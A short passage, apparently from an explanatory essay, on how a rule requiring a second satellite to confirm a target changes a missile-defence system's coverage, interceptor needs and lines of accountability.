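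Waiting for the second satellite adds safety but reduces the area each interceptor can cover. If the wait takes 15 of the interceptor's 100 seconds of flight, its reach falls to 85 per cent and the area it covers to about 72 per cent. The government would then need roughly 38 per cent more interceptors to cover the same area, or would have to accept gaps. Engineers could avoid part of this loss of coverage by having both satellites track the object from the start.

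An engineer might have added the second satellite without any of this oversight, and the first system would have performed equally well that evening. The components of oversight make it more likely that someone looks for the problem, and they establish who is responsible for the solution, even when the result is bad. In seven of the 2,000 cases, the object is a missile, but the second satellite fails to confirm it and the system holds fire. The defences that attack warheads in space may still stop it. If they fail, investigators will find that the president signed the rule that let the missile through.
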